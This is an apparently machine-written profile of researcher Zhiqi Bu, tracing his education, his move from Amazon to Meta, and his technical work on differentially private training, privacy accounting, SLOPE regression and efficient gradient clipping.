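# Zhiqi Bu: from a Penn PhD in applied mathematics to Amazon and Meta

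## Education and posts from 2012 to 2026, and the basic privacy terms

Zhiqi Bu (卜至祺), who also goes by Woody, is a mathematician and machine-learning researcher, originally from China. He is a research scientist at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research group, and studies deep learning optimisation, which covers how to adjust a neural network's parameters during training and how to do it with less computing. He came to Meta from Amazon, which he had joined in 2022. Most of his papers from the Amazon years concern differential privacy (DP), a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation. Several later ones concern machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model to behave as if it had not been trained on chosen data.

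### From Cambridge to a Penn doctorate

Bu entered Cambridge in 2012 and received a BA with honours in mathematics in 2015. He went on to an MA in mathematics at Columbia University, which he dates to 2016 on his homepage. He then spent half a year as a visiting scholar at KAUST, a research university in Saudi Arabia, where David Keyes advised him at the Extreme Computing Research Center.

The Columbia date is one of the few points on which accounts of his life disagree. The biography under his interview with RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute, dates the degree to 2017 and adds that he specialised in finance. The earlier year fits better, since he spent six months at KAUST before starting his doctorate in 2017. He may have finished the courses in one year and received the degree in the next.

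Bu did his doctorate in applied mathematics and computational science at the University of Pennsylvania, on a Benjamin Franklin Fellowship. His two advisers were Weijie Su, who is in the statistics department of the Wharton School, the university's business school, and Qi Long, who is in the biostatistics department of the Perelman School of Medicine. Wharton's *Weijie Su* lists Su as Professor of Statistics and Data Science, with interests including optimisation, high-dimensional inference and privacy-preserving data analysis.

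The publication record confirms that Bu worked with both advisers. His entry in dblp, a public bibliography of computer science, lists two works from 2019, his first year in print. He wrote one, on sparse regression, with Su and two other statisticians, and the other, on private deep learning, with Su, Long and Jinshuo Dong. During his PhD he also received a Cambridge MA (2020), which he marks on his homepage as "not a degree", and an MA in statistics from Wharton (2021). He defended his thesis in November 2021.

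He also did four internships. In 2018 he interned as a data scientist at the United Nations in New York. In the summer of 2020 he interned in the algorithms group at Microsoft Research, where Janardhan Kulkarni and Sergey Yekhanin hosted him. In 2021 he interned at Baidu's US laboratory and at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. His list of talks includes one at Microsoft Research in 2020, two at Baidu Research in Seattle in 2021 and one at AWS in New York that same year, all on deep learning with differential privacy.

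The RBC Borealis biography and the University of Minnesota's *Machine Learning Seminar with Zhiqi Bu*, the notice of a talk he gave in 2023, both list Bu's Cambridge and Penn degrees. The two biographies agree almost word for word, so they probably come from one text that he supplied and are weaker evidence than two independent sources would be. Kulkarni is a co-author on two of Bu's 2021 papers, which supports the Microsoft internship. Bu's own account is the only source for the KAUST and United Nations entries, the Baidu internship and the month of his thesis defence, though people don't usually get such details about themselves wrong.

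The dates he gives for his papers need slightly more care. He lists an unlearning paper under the 2024 meeting of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, but his author page in the ACL Anthology, the field's archive, lists it in the 2025 proceedings. The preprint came out in October 2024, which may explain the slip.

### Amazon and the move to Meta

Bu joined AWS in 2022 as an applied research scientist and later moved to Amazon AGI, which builds the company's large models. He spent his first years there mostly on making differentially private training more efficient. He told RBC Borealis that he chose the field because trustworthy machine learning ought to matter to anyone who cares about more than a model's accuracy, and because differential privacy was still young enough to leave a lot to explore. He also said he was surprised by how fast neural networks had grown from five layers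 in 2015 to billions of parameters.

At Amazon AGI he also worked on the company's own language models. He writes on his homepage that he trained Titan and Nova, two families of Amazon models which he calls "Amazon's ChatGPT". He describes his part in Nova as pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns from broad data.

Some of this can be checked against Amazon's technical report on the Nova models (Amazon, 2025), which lists Bu among several hundred contributors. Amazon counted people as contributors only if they had spent at least 20% of the programme's running time on it and had made a measurable difference to some part of the result. The report separately acknowledges people who only supported the work. Bu was therefore a real participant by the company's own standard. But the report doesn't specify who did what, and Amazon asks readers to cite "Amazon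 AGI" as its sole author. Bu's own statements are the only source for his work on pre-training and for everything about Titan. The contributor list also includes several of his co-authors on privacy or unlearning papers, such as Sheng Zha, Anil Ramakrishna, Kai-Wei Chang and Mingyi Hong, which suggests that overlapping teams produced the research papers and the product work.

He has since left Amazon, but he gives no date for the move. *BLUR*, a preprint on unlearning (Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues, 2025), still listed him at Amazon AGI in June 2025. A copy of his homepage stored on 18 December 2025 already names FAIR. He therefore probably moved in the second half of 2025, though researchers sometimes list the employer for whom they did the work rather than their employer at the time of publication. *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (Bu, Xu and Mao, 2026) gave his full affiliation in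 February 2026 as "FAIR, Meta Superintelligence Labs".

### Two papers from Meta

Both of his papers from Meta are about the computing that training requires, and neither deals with privacy. The computing needed for each training step is proportional to the number of parameters, so in *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, Bu (2025) starts with a tiny model that has one layer, or none, between its input and output stages. He trains it for 80% of the steps, then inserts the missing layers with random values, which saves about 80% of the compute. On a GPT-2-type model with 60 layers and 7 billion parameters, the final loss (the measure of prediction error) came within 0.2% of what ordinary training reached. The learning rate, or the size of each step, has to stay constant until after the expansion. If it has already begun to fall, the expanded model does not catch up with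 one trained the ordinary way. On LLAMA3 and DeepSeekV3 designs with no more than 2 billion parameters, he measured gains of three to five times.

Bu, Xu and Mao predict the final loss from the learning rate. They borrow a formula from convex optimisation, the theory of bowl-shaped problems, which neural networks are not, and fit its constants to real training runs:

final loss ≈ L + a/(Tη) + bη

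T is the number of steps, η is the peak learning rate, L is the loss that no amount of training removes, and a and b are fitted constants. Lowering η increases the middle term and raising it increases the last, so the best η shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The fitted laws extrapolate to training runs up to 80 times longer and models up to 70 times larger.

### Differential privacy

In the RBC Borealis interview, Bu said that large language models memorise parts of their training data, and that the right adversarial prompt can extract sensitive information. Deleting names from the data beforehand is not enough, because a combination of harmless details can still identify a person. Differential privacy instead puts a condition on the training procedure itself.

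Take two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one of them contains one extra record. Such datasets are called neighbours. (Some authors replace a record instead of adding one, which changes the constants a little.) Let M be a procedure that involves chance, for example a training run that takes in a dataset and puts out a model. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set E of possible outputs,

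Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. Epsilon (ε) bounds the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 0.1, no outcome can become more than about 10% more likely because one person's record is in the data. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is almost 3,000. Delta (δ) allows for rare failures of that bound. A procedure that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. With a million records and δ = 0.001, it would expose about a thousand people. Practitioners therefore keep δ below one divided by the number of records.

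Suppose an attacker examines the finished model to tell whether a certain person's record was in the training data, and wrongly says it was in 1% of the cases where it was not. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, no method can detect more than about 2.7% of the cases where the record was there. With ε = 8, the definition alone would allow a detection rate of 99.97%. Real attacks usually fall well short of the limit, but a guarantee at ε = 8 is much weaker than it may sound.

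Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, so nobody can establish it by inspecting a finished model. ε and δ stay the same whatever people do with the model afterwards, as long as they don't go back to the training data.

### DP-SGD and clipping

Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the computer draws a batch of B training examples and works out for each example i the gradient gᵢ, a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest. It then moves the parameters a small distance against the average. DP-SGD, the standard private version, changes this step in two places:

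w_new = w − (η/B) · (Σ cᵢgᵢ + σR·z), with cᵢ = min(1, R/‖gᵢ‖)

Here w stands for the model's current parameters and η for the learning rate. The sum runs over the examples in the batch. Each gᵢ is a per-sample gradient, which is computed from one example and points opposite to the change that would reduce the model's error on that example. The gradient's length is ‖gᵢ‖.

The factor cᵢ limits each gradient to a maximum length R. If a gradient is shorter than R, the factor is 1. If it is longer, the factor shrinks it to length R without changing its direction. With R = 1, a gradient of length 0.5 is unchanged, while one of length 10 is multiplied by 0.1. This clipping ensures that adding or removing one person's example changes the sum of the gradients by at most R. Otherwise, a single unusual example could change the model by any amount, and no fixed amount of noise would hide its effect.

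The last term adds the noise, where z is a list of independent draws from the standard normal distribution, one for each parameter, and σ is the noise multiplier. Doubling R doubles both the largest possible influence of one example and the noise that covers it, so privacy depends on σ rather than R. R still affects how well the model learns. A low R distorts the average because it shrinks the largest gradients the most, and a high R adds more noise.

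One such step reveals little about any individual, but training takes thousands of steps, and the privacy losses accumulate. The total (ε, δ) depends on σ, the number of steps and the share of the dataset in each random batch. One of Bu's doctoral papers deals with the mathematical problem of adding up these losses without overstating the total.

The noise also grows with the size of the model. Its typical length is σR times the square root of the number of parameters, while the sum of the clipped gradients can't be longer than B times R. For a model with 100 million parameters, σ = 1 and a batch of 1,000, the noise in a single step is at least ten times as long as the signal. But the noise points in a new random direction at each step, so it partly cancels over many steps while the signal persists. Bu told RBC Borealis that earlier work had reached high accuracy under strong privacy but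 required a lot of computing.

Clipping makes DP-SGD slower and increases its memory use. Standard training needs only the sum of the gradients, which the hardware can produce directly, but DP-SGD must compute the length of each gradient before adding them up. According to the University of Minnesota notice, DP-SGD takes 2 to 1,000 times as much time and memory as standard training, depending on the implementation.

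### Unlearning and retraining

Differential privacy protects everyone in the data in advance. Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data after a model has been trained, for example when a person invokes the legal "right to be forgotten" or a publisher wants its books removed. Reisizadeh and colleagues define the forget set as the data whose influence on the model should be removed, and the retain set as samples that help preserve the model's usefulness.

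The reference point for unlearning is full retraining, in which a new model is trained from scratch without the data to be deleted (the forget set), so that data cannot influence it. Reisizadeh and colleagues note that this is often infeasible for a large language model because there is so much training data. A company that receives deletion requests every week would also have to retrain every week. Unlearning methods therefore adjust the finished model's parameters for a comparatively short time, aiming to match the behaviour of a retrained model. Since usually nobody has trained that second model, researchers cannot compare the two directly and instead test what information the unlearned model retains.

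A model trained with differential privacy at a small ε has already nearly unlearned any single record, since leaving that record out would hardly have changed the distribution of outcomes. The protection is weaker for groups of records. Leaving out one record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, but for k records the bound grows to e^(kε). At ε = 1, that is a factor of up to 2.7 for one record and 22,000 for ten. A request to remove a whole book, or everything a model has learned about some subject, covers far more text than ten records.

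## Doctoral work at Penn: sparse regression and a new measure of privacy loss

Bu's two papers from 2019, one on sparse regression and the other on private deep learning, both take a statistical approach by analyzing how large an error to expect.

### SLOPE and approximate message passing

Suppose a geneticist has measurements from 500 patients and wants to know which of 1,000 genes affect a disease. With more unknown coefficients than measurements, infinitely many combinations fit the data perfectly. If most genes have no effect, the geneticist can add a penalty on large coefficients to the fitting error and so push most of them to zero. The best-known method of this kind, the Lasso, charges every coefficient at the same rate λ. SLOPE sorts the coefficients by absolute size and charges the largest at the highest rate. It chooses the coefficients b that minimise

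½‖y − Xb‖² + λ₁|b|₍₁₎ + λ₂|b|₍₂₎ + … + λₚ|b|₍ₚ₎, with λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₚ ≥ 0

Here y holds the n measurements, X is the table of predictors, p is the number of coefficients and |b|₍₁₎ is their largest absolute value. For the coefficients 5, −3 and 0, a Lasso with λ = 2 gives a penalty of 16, while SLOPE with rates 3, 2 and 1 gives 15 + 6 + 0 = 21. If the −3 became −6, its rate would rise to 3 and the rate for the 5 would fall to 2.

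Earlier work had shown that SLOPE attains the best possible worst-case error for certain random designs, even if the user doesn't know how many coefficients are non-zero. It had also shown that, with independent predictors, SLOPE controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the variables it selects. The Lasso does not have both properties. But because SLOPE's penalty on each coefficient depends on all the others, much of the mathematics developed for the Lasso does not apply to SLOPE.

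At the NeurIPS conference, Bu, Klusowski and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Analysis and Statistical Estimation of SLOPE via Approximate Message Passing*, offered a way round this. Bu's co-authors were Jason Klusowski of Rutgers, Cynthia Rush of Columbia and his adviser Weijie Su. Approximate message passing (AMP) repeats two steps:

b_new = shrink(b + Xᵀz)

z_new = y − X·b_new + (k/n)·z

The first step corrects the current estimate b using the leftover error z, then shrinks the result according to SLOPE's penalty. The second step recomputes the leftover error. The last term in this step, where k is the number of distinct non-zero sizes among the new coefficients, distinguishes AMP from ordinary gradient methods.

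In a noiseless simulation with 500 measurements and 1,000 coefficients, about a tenth of them non-zero, AMP came within 10⁻⁶ of the SLOPE solution in 40 iterations. The standard gradient method, ISTA, needed 9,161, and its accelerated form, FISTA, 604. The difference was much smaller for determining which coefficients are non-zero, which took AMP 30 iterations, FISTA 47 and ISTA 60.

The extra term also makes the error predictable. With it, the input to the shrinking step behaves like the true coefficients plus Gaussian noise, and a simple recursion gives the size τ of that noise at each iteration. The team proved that AMP converges to the SLOPE solution as n and p grow in a fixed ratio. The mean squared error of SLOPE therefore approaches (n/p)(τ² − s²), where τ is now the recursion's limit and s² is the variance of the measurement noise. The existing proof for the Lasso assumed at most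 n non-zero coefficients. SLOPE can have more, but their number of distinct sizes cannot exceed n, and the new proof relies on that limit instead.

The theorem requires the entries of X to be independent Gaussian draws. Genes, like most real predictors, are correlated, so the predicted error would be at best a guide for the geneticist.

### Gaussian differential privacy

Bu wrote his other 2019 paper, *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Bu, Dong and colleagues, 2019), with his two advisers and Dong. It is about how to add up the privacy losses of thousands of DP-SGD steps.

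An attacker who knows the whole dataset except whether one person is in it can try to guess that from the trained model. The attacker can raise a false alarm or miss someone who is there, and can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. For each false-alarm rate α, the trade-off function f(α) gives the lowest miss rate that any attack can achieve. A higher curve means better privacy, up to f(α) = 1 − α, where the model reveals nothing and the attacker can do no better than guess blindly.

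Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, proposed this whole curve as the privacy guarantee, in place of the two numbers ε and δ. They also singled out a family of curves with one parameter, μ. A procedure is μ-GDP if telling two neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as telling, from a single draw, whether it came from N(0,1) or N(μ,1). These are two bell curves of the same width whose centres lie μ apart. The miss rate is then at least

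G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an attacker can detect at most 1.8% of the people present if μ = 0.23, about 9% if μ = 1 and 37% if μ = 2.

GDP guarantees are easy to combine because the total μ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the individual μs. Dong, Roth and Su also proved a central limit theorem for privacy. The combined trade-off function of many very private steps tends towards G_μ for some μ, just as the sum of many small random quantities tends towards a bell curve.

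Bu and his co-authors applied this theorem to DP-SGD. The existing method came from Abadi, Chu and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, whose "moments accountant" computes an upper bound on ε numerically. Dong, Roth and Su had already analysed DP-SGD with batches of a fixed size. Bu's team instead let each record enter each batch independently with probability B/n, and arrived at a short formula:

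μ ≈ (B/n) · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1))

B is the average batch size, n the number of records, T the number of steps and σ the noise multiplier. Quadrupling the number of steps doubles μ. Reducing the noise raises μ more sharply, because σ sits inside an exponential. Lowering σ from 1.3 to 0.7 nearly triples μ. The same formula holds for a private version of Adam, a popular alternative to SGD, because Adam's additional calculations use only gradients that already contain the noise.

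One of the paper's experiments used MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, with batches of 256, σ = 1.3 and 15 epochs (passes through the data). B/n is then 0.00427 and T is about 3,516. Since e^(1/1.69) − 1 = 0.807, the square root is 53.3 and μ comes to 0.227, which agrees with the 0.23 in the paper. The team converted μ into ε with an exact formula and compared the result with the moments accountant:

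| Dataset and task | σ | Epochs | Private result | Non-private result | μ | ε from μ | ε from moments accountant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits | 1.3 | 15 | 95.0% | – | 0.23 | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| MNIST, digits | 0.7 | 45 | 97.0% | – | 1.13 | 5.07 | 7.10 |
| MNIST, digits | 0.5 | 100 | 98.0% | – | 4.78 | 31.12 | 32.40 |
| Adult, income above $50,000 | 0.55 | 18 | 84.0% | 84.5% | 2.03 | 10.20 | 14.70 |
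| IMDb, film reviews | 0.56 | 9 | 83.8% | 84.7% | 2.07 | 10.43 | 15.24 |
| MovieLens, film ratings | 0.6 | 20 | error 0.915 | error 0.893 | 1.94 | 10.61 | 15.39 |

The percentages are test accuracies, and δ is 10⁻⁵ except for MovieLens, where it is 10⁻⁶. Private training lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on Adult and IMDb, though the networks were small and the guarantees weak. At μ = 2, an attacker could identify up to 37% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of those who were not in it.

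The (ε, δ) pair records only one point of a training run's privacy curve, so it can give a much looser limit on detection than μ does. In the second MNIST row, the definition alone would allow a detection rate of 99.4% at 1% false alarms with ε = 5.07 and δ = 10⁻⁵, while μ = 1.13 limits the rate to 11.6% for the same training run.

A lower calculated ε also leaves room to reduce the noise. On MNIST, the team reduced σ from 0.7 to 0.638 while keeping the calculated ε at 8.68 after 70 epochs. The network then reached 97% accuracy after 45 epochs instead of 64, based on one run at each noise level.

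### The formula can understate the loss

That saving is real only if the formula is accurate, and the formula is exact only in the limit of infinitely many steps, each with a vanishing effect. For a finite run, it can overestimate or underestimate the true privacy loss. Bu's team compared the exact and approximate trade-off curves for one MNIST setting and found a close match. But ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ depends on events with a probability of about one in 100,000, which are far too rare to show up in a plot of the whole curve, and central limit approximations are usually least accurate for such rare events.

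Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, measured the discrepancy. They worked with the privacy loss of each step, the logarithm of how much more likely the observed output is with the person's record than without it. These losses add up over the steps, so combining the distributions for single steps gives the distribution of the total. They computed this on a fine grid, using the fast Fourier transform, and proved bounds on the rounding error. In a test on DP-SGD with a sampling probability of 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷, their upper and lower bounds on ε almost coincided. The GDP formula gave values well below these bounds, and the moments accountant gave values well above them.

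So in the first row of the table, 1.19 is a guarantee, while 0.83 is only an estimate. Underestimating ε seems to me a worse mistake than overestimating it. An overestimate sacrifices some accuracy, but with an underestimate people get less protection than they were promised.

The criticism came from people with ties to Bu. DBLP lists Gopi and Lee as co-authors of another of his 2021 papers, and they thank Kulkarni and Yekhanin, his hosts at Microsoft, for encouraging the work.

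Some developers did adopt the GDP approach. The software package *deepee*, described in *Medical imaging deep learning with differential privacy*, uses it for privacy budgeting. For calculating ε, numerical accounting is now the safer choice and probably the more common one, because Gopi and colleagues published their code and the computing time grows only with the square root of the number of steps. The objection applies to the limit formula, not to the definition of μ-GDP. A practitioner can compute the privacy curve numerically and then report the result as a μ. Researchers still propose GDP for this purpose, as in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025).

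### Clipping, noise and over-confident models

Bu next examined how DP-SGD affects training. Bu, Wang and Long (2021), in *On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, analysed training with an extremely small learning rate η, where the path of the parameters becomes a smooth curve. In that limit the noise has no effect on the path. Covering a given distance takes about 1/η steps, each adding noise of size η. The noise from different steps partly cancels, so its total is only about √η, which shrinks as η does.

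Clipping does change the path, because it shortens some gradients more than others. Suppose one example has a gradient of length 10 and two others have gradients of length 1 in nearly the opposite direction. Their sum points roughly the same way as the long gradient. After clipping to length 1, the sum points roughly the same way as the two short ones, and the step increases the average loss. Bu, Wang and Long proved that the loss can therefore rise during training. If the loss settles, it still does so at zero when the clipping applies to the whole gradient, but it may settle above zero when each layer has its own limit.

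The three authors acknowledge that the noise does matter in real training, which takes steps of a finite size. Their theory also assumes that every step uses the full dataset, and it describes the end of training, which private runs seldom reach before using up their privacy budget.

Their remedy, "global clipping", discards any gradient longer than Z and multiplies the rest by the same factor, R/Z. No example can then contribute more than R, so the privacy guarantee is unchanged, and the sum keeps its direction if Z is large enough. This amounts to ordinary clipping with a high limit and a rescaled learning rate. In the journal version, Bu, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore compare small and large clipping limits, and report that small limits usually give the best accuracy but produce poorly calibrated models.

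A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. In the 2021 experiments on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, a private model with standard clipping had an average confidence of 75.3% and an accuracy of 47.6%. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was reported as 20.0%. That figure can't come from the same measurement as the other two, since the average gap can't be smaller than the overall difference of 27.7 points. The calibration error was 13.9% for a non-private model and 3.3% for a private model with global clipping, but accuracy also fell to 43.5% with global clipping. On MNIST, global clipping reduced calibration error from 2.5% to 0.5% and accuracy from 96% to 95%.

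The third test used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other. The team switched to global clipping only for the last 2,500 of about 54,000 steps. The calibration error fell from 22.0% to 17.6%, still above the non-private model's 13.0%. Accuracy fell from 74.1% to 73.1%.

All the ε values in these experiments come from the central limit formula, which gives far too low a value for the SNLI run. The noise multiplier was only 0.4, and each example entered about three batches on average, so a person's total privacy loss came from a few large contributions instead of thousands of small ones. The paper gives ε = 1.25 at δ = 1/550,152. Privacy accounting for DP-SGD normally assumes an attacker who sees every step. Such an attacker could guess that a person's record is in the data if, at any step, the noisy sum measured along that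 person's gradient exceeds 7.1 standard deviations of the noise. In the worst case, the probability of this is about 6.7 in a million if the record is in the data and 0.034 in a million if it is not. By the definition of differential privacy, ε must then be at least 4.9 at the same δ. The comparison between the two kinds of clipping still holds, because both runs used the same amount of noise.

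## Making private training cheap: the work at Amazon

Most of the papers Bu wrote at Amazon aim to reduce the time and memory that clipping takes. Clipping is demanding because the program must measure each example's gradient separately. It can store all the gradients in a batch at once, but one gradient for GPT2-large, a language model with 774 million parameters, fills about 3 gigabytes. A batch of 100 examples would need about 300 gigabytes, several times the memory of a large graphics processor (GPU). Processing the examples one at a time saves memory but loses the parallel computing that makes GPUs fast.

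### Random projections

Bu first worked on this problem during his Microsoft internship. Bu, Gopi and colleagues (2021) estimated gradient lengths instead of computing them in *Fast and Memory Efficient Differentially Private-SGD via JL Projections*. Let v be a list of independent standard normal draws, one per parameter. Its dot product with a gradient g is normal with standard deviation ‖g‖, so the average square of r such products estimates ‖g‖². The estimated length is typically off by about 22% for r = 10 and 13% for r = 30. Software can compute these products for a whole batch without forming the gradients, during the forward pass in which the network makes its predictions. It then multiplies each example's loss by its clipping factor and runs one ordinary backward pass, which computes the gradient layer by layer from the output to the input.

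If an estimate is too low, the gradient stays over the length limit and the example has too much influence. The team accounted for this with trade-off functions, the curves used to define GDP. Fewer projections make training faster but raise ε.

They tested the method on a small recurrent network with 598,274 parameters and 25,000 film reviews. One epoch took 12 seconds without privacy and 19,317 seconds (more than five hours) with Google's TensorFlow Privacy library. With projections, it took 41 seconds for r = 1, 243 for r = 10 and 675 for r = 30. The slowest of these is 29 times faster than the library but 56 times slower than training without privacy.

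TensorFlow Privacy was also easy to beat on speed. In *Enabling Fast Differentially Private SGD via Just-in-Time Compilation and Vectorization*, Subramani, Vadivelu and Kamath (2021) nearly matched non-private speeds in many cases just by compiling the code better. Bu's later methods compute the gradient lengths exactly.

### The ghost norm

Take one layer of a network that reads a text of T tokens (words or parts of words). Each token t enters the layer as a list aₜ of d numbers, which the layer multiplies by a d-by-p table of weights. During the backward pass the computer works out eₜ, a list of p numbers that says how the loss changes with the layer's output for that token. The gradient for the weights is the sum of the tables aₜᵀeₜ over all tokens. The dot product of two such tables, aₛᵀeₛ and aₜᵀeₜ, equals (aₛ·aₜ)(eₛ·eₜ), so the squared length of the sum is

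‖g‖² = Σₛ Σₜ (aₛ·aₜ)(eₛ·eₜ)

The products aₛ·aₜ fill one T-by-T matrix and the products eₛ·eₜ fill another. The computer multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results, without storing the gradient. With a single token, the gradient's length is ‖a‖ times ‖e‖, so if a has length 3 and e has length 2, the gradient has length 6. Adding the squared lengths of all the layers' gradients gives the squared length of the whole gradient.

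This trick predates Bu's work. Goodfellow published the single-token case in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (2015). In *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (2020), Lee and Kifer clipped gradients by reweighting the losses and running a second backward pass. In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021), Li, Tramèr and colleagues extended Goodfellow's formula to text and called the result ghost clipping.

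In *Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy*, written at Penn, Bu, Mao and Xu (2022) extended the ghost norm to convolutional layers, which slide small filters over an image. T is then the number of positions in the layer's output, which can be very large. They therefore use the ghost norm in a layer only if 2T² is smaller than the layer's number of weights, and otherwise form the per-sample gradient.

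A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 589,824 weights. For a text of 100 tokens, the two matrices hold 20,000 numbers, so the ghost norm needs far less memory than forming the gradient. For 1,024 tokens they hold 2,097,152, so forming the gradient takes less memory, as it does for any text of 544 tokens or more.

The contrast is more extreme for images. In the first layer of VGG-11, an image classifier, the ghost norm needs 5 billion numbers per example and the per-sample gradient about 1,700. In the later layers, the ghost norm needs fewer numbers than the per-sample gradient. Over the whole network, the ghost norm alone needs 5.3 billion numbers, per-sample gradients alone 133 million, and the mixed rule 3.4 million.

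On ResNet-18, another image classifier, the mixed method used 3.31 gigabytes of memory, compared with 3.30 for non-private training. Opacus, a widely used library for private training, ran out of memory on a 16-gigabyte GPU. But the mixed method took 37 seconds per epoch, compared with 14 for non-private training, mostly because of the second backward pass.

The paper also reports 83.0% accuracy at ε = 1 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, up from a previous best of 67.4%. Much of the gain probably came from using a larger model that was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger dataset than the ImageNet-1k used for the earlier model. Bu, Mao and Xu got 71.9% at ε = 1 with a model pre-trained on ImageNet-1k, but their result at ε = 2 was slightly worse than that of the earlier work.

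### Book-keeping

At Amazon, Bu wrote three papers in 2022 with his colleagues Sheng Zha and George Karypis and with Yu-Xiang Wang, a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara. One of them, *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost*, removed the second backward pass.

Standard training does three large multiplications per layer. The first is the forward pass, the second computes e and hands it down to the layer below, and the third combines a and e into the gradient for the weights. Ghost clipping does five, because it runs both backward steps twice. The book-keeping method works as follows:

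1. Run the forward pass and store a for each layer.
2. Run the backward pass, computing and storing only e.
3. Compute each example's gradient length with the ghost norm, and from it the clipping factor.
4. Multiply each example's stored e by its factor and combine it with a, which gives the sum of the clipped gradients directly.
5. Add the noise and update the parameters.

That makes three large multiplications again, plus the computation for the ghost norm. In the 768-by-768 layer, the ghost norm adds about 9% to the computation for a text of 100 tokens but 89% for 1,024 tokens, so a hybrid version applies the mixed rule here too. Goodfellow had sketched the central step in 2015: rescale the stored e and rerun only the last multiplication. Bu's team turned it into a method for large networks and removed unnecessary work from the first backward pass.

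In the version published at ICML 2023, book-keeping trains GPT2-large at 83% of the non-private speed, with less than 1% more memory. That is 36% faster than the most efficient earlier private method. RoBERTa-large, a language model for classification, reaches 77% of non-private speed, and BEiT-large, an image model, reaches 76%. GPT2 should lose only about 3% of its speed, based on the number of operations. Bu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the way PyTorch, the framework they used, gives access to a and e.

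They released the code as fastDP, an open-source library on Amazon's GitHub account. A short addition to an ordinary PyTorch training script makes the training private, and the library works with different clipping rules, privacy accountants and ways of spreading training across GPUs.

Independent tests support the memory savings of ghost clipping, on which book-keeping builds. PyTorch's *Enabling Fast Gradient Clipping and Ghost Clipping in Opacus* announced that Opacus had adopted it. In a test that fine-tuned the last layers of BERT, a language model, with batches of 1,024, ghost clipping used 12.7 gigabytes of memory, the same as non-private training, and took 5 seconds per step instead of 4.2. The older version of Opacus ran out of memory at a batch size of 512. In an internal Meta test on a model with roughly 100 billion parameters, 40 million of them trainable, ghost clipping reduced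 memory use by 95%. PyTorch did not include fastDP in the comparison, but named book-keeping as a possible way to avoid ghost clipping's second backward pass.

### Automatic clipping

Faster steps help little if a developer must repeat the whole training run to find a good clipping threshold R. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, doubling the best R can lower a private ResNet-18's accuracy from 45% to 31%, and quadrupling it can lower accuracy to 0.1%. Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022) removed the threshold in *Automatic Clipping*.

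They noticed that the best private results often came from a very small R. In one GPT2 experiment, every gradient was longer than R at every step. Clipping then rescales all gradients to the same length, and R multiplies both the signal and the noise. In plain DP-SGD, doubling R has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. In Adam, which divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, R cancels out. The new rule therefore replaces the clipped sum with

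Σ gᵢ/(‖gᵢ‖ + 0.01) + σz

No example contributes a gradient longer than 1, so the privacy guarantee is the same as before. The constant 0.01 preserves a little information about each gradient's original length. Suppose two gradients of length 10 and 1 point in opposite directions. Without the constant, both would have length 1 and cancel exactly, and training would stall. With it, their lengths become 0.999 and 0.990, which leaves a small step in the right direction.

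Bu and colleagues proved that the true gradient shrinks to zero at the same asymptotic rate as in standard SGD if the per-sample gradients scatter symmetrically around their mean. This assumption excludes the lopsided batches in which clipping can reverse a step's direction. Bu later developed another remedy for this bias with Xinwei Zhang, Mingyi Hong and Steven Wu, which adds the part of the gradient that clipping removes back into later steps.

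The accuracy gains are small. On CIFAR-10, a simpler relative of CIFAR-100, automatic clipping reached 92.7% at ε = 2, compared with 92.4% for standard clipping. On a task where GPT2 generated restaurant descriptions from structured data, automatic clipping scored slightly higher at ε = 8 and slightly lower at ε = 3. The main benefit is less tuning, because a developer who would have tried five values of R for every learning rate needs only a fifth of the runs. Fewer runs also help privacy, because choosing settings by their results on private data leaks some information, and most experiments don't count that leak in ε. A concurrent paper from another group proposed the same algorithm. In 2025, Ruixuan Liu and Bu added a method that also sets the learning rate automatically.

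### Training only the biases

A network layer multiplies its input by weights and then adds one number, called a bias, to each output. A 768-by-768 layer has 589,824 weights but only 768 biases. In *Differentially Private Bias-Term Fine-tuning of Foundation Models* (2022), Bu, Wang and colleagues keep the weights of a pre-trained model fixed and train only the biases, which are usually about 0.1% of the parameters. They call the method DP-BiTFiT.

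An example's gradient for the biases is the sum of its eₜ over all tokens. This sum doesn't depend on the inputs a, so the computer doesn't have to store them, and they take up most of the memory in ordinary training. The computer also skips the multiplication that produces the weight gradient, which leaves two large multiplications. The total noise is smaller too, because it is added to fewer trained parameters.

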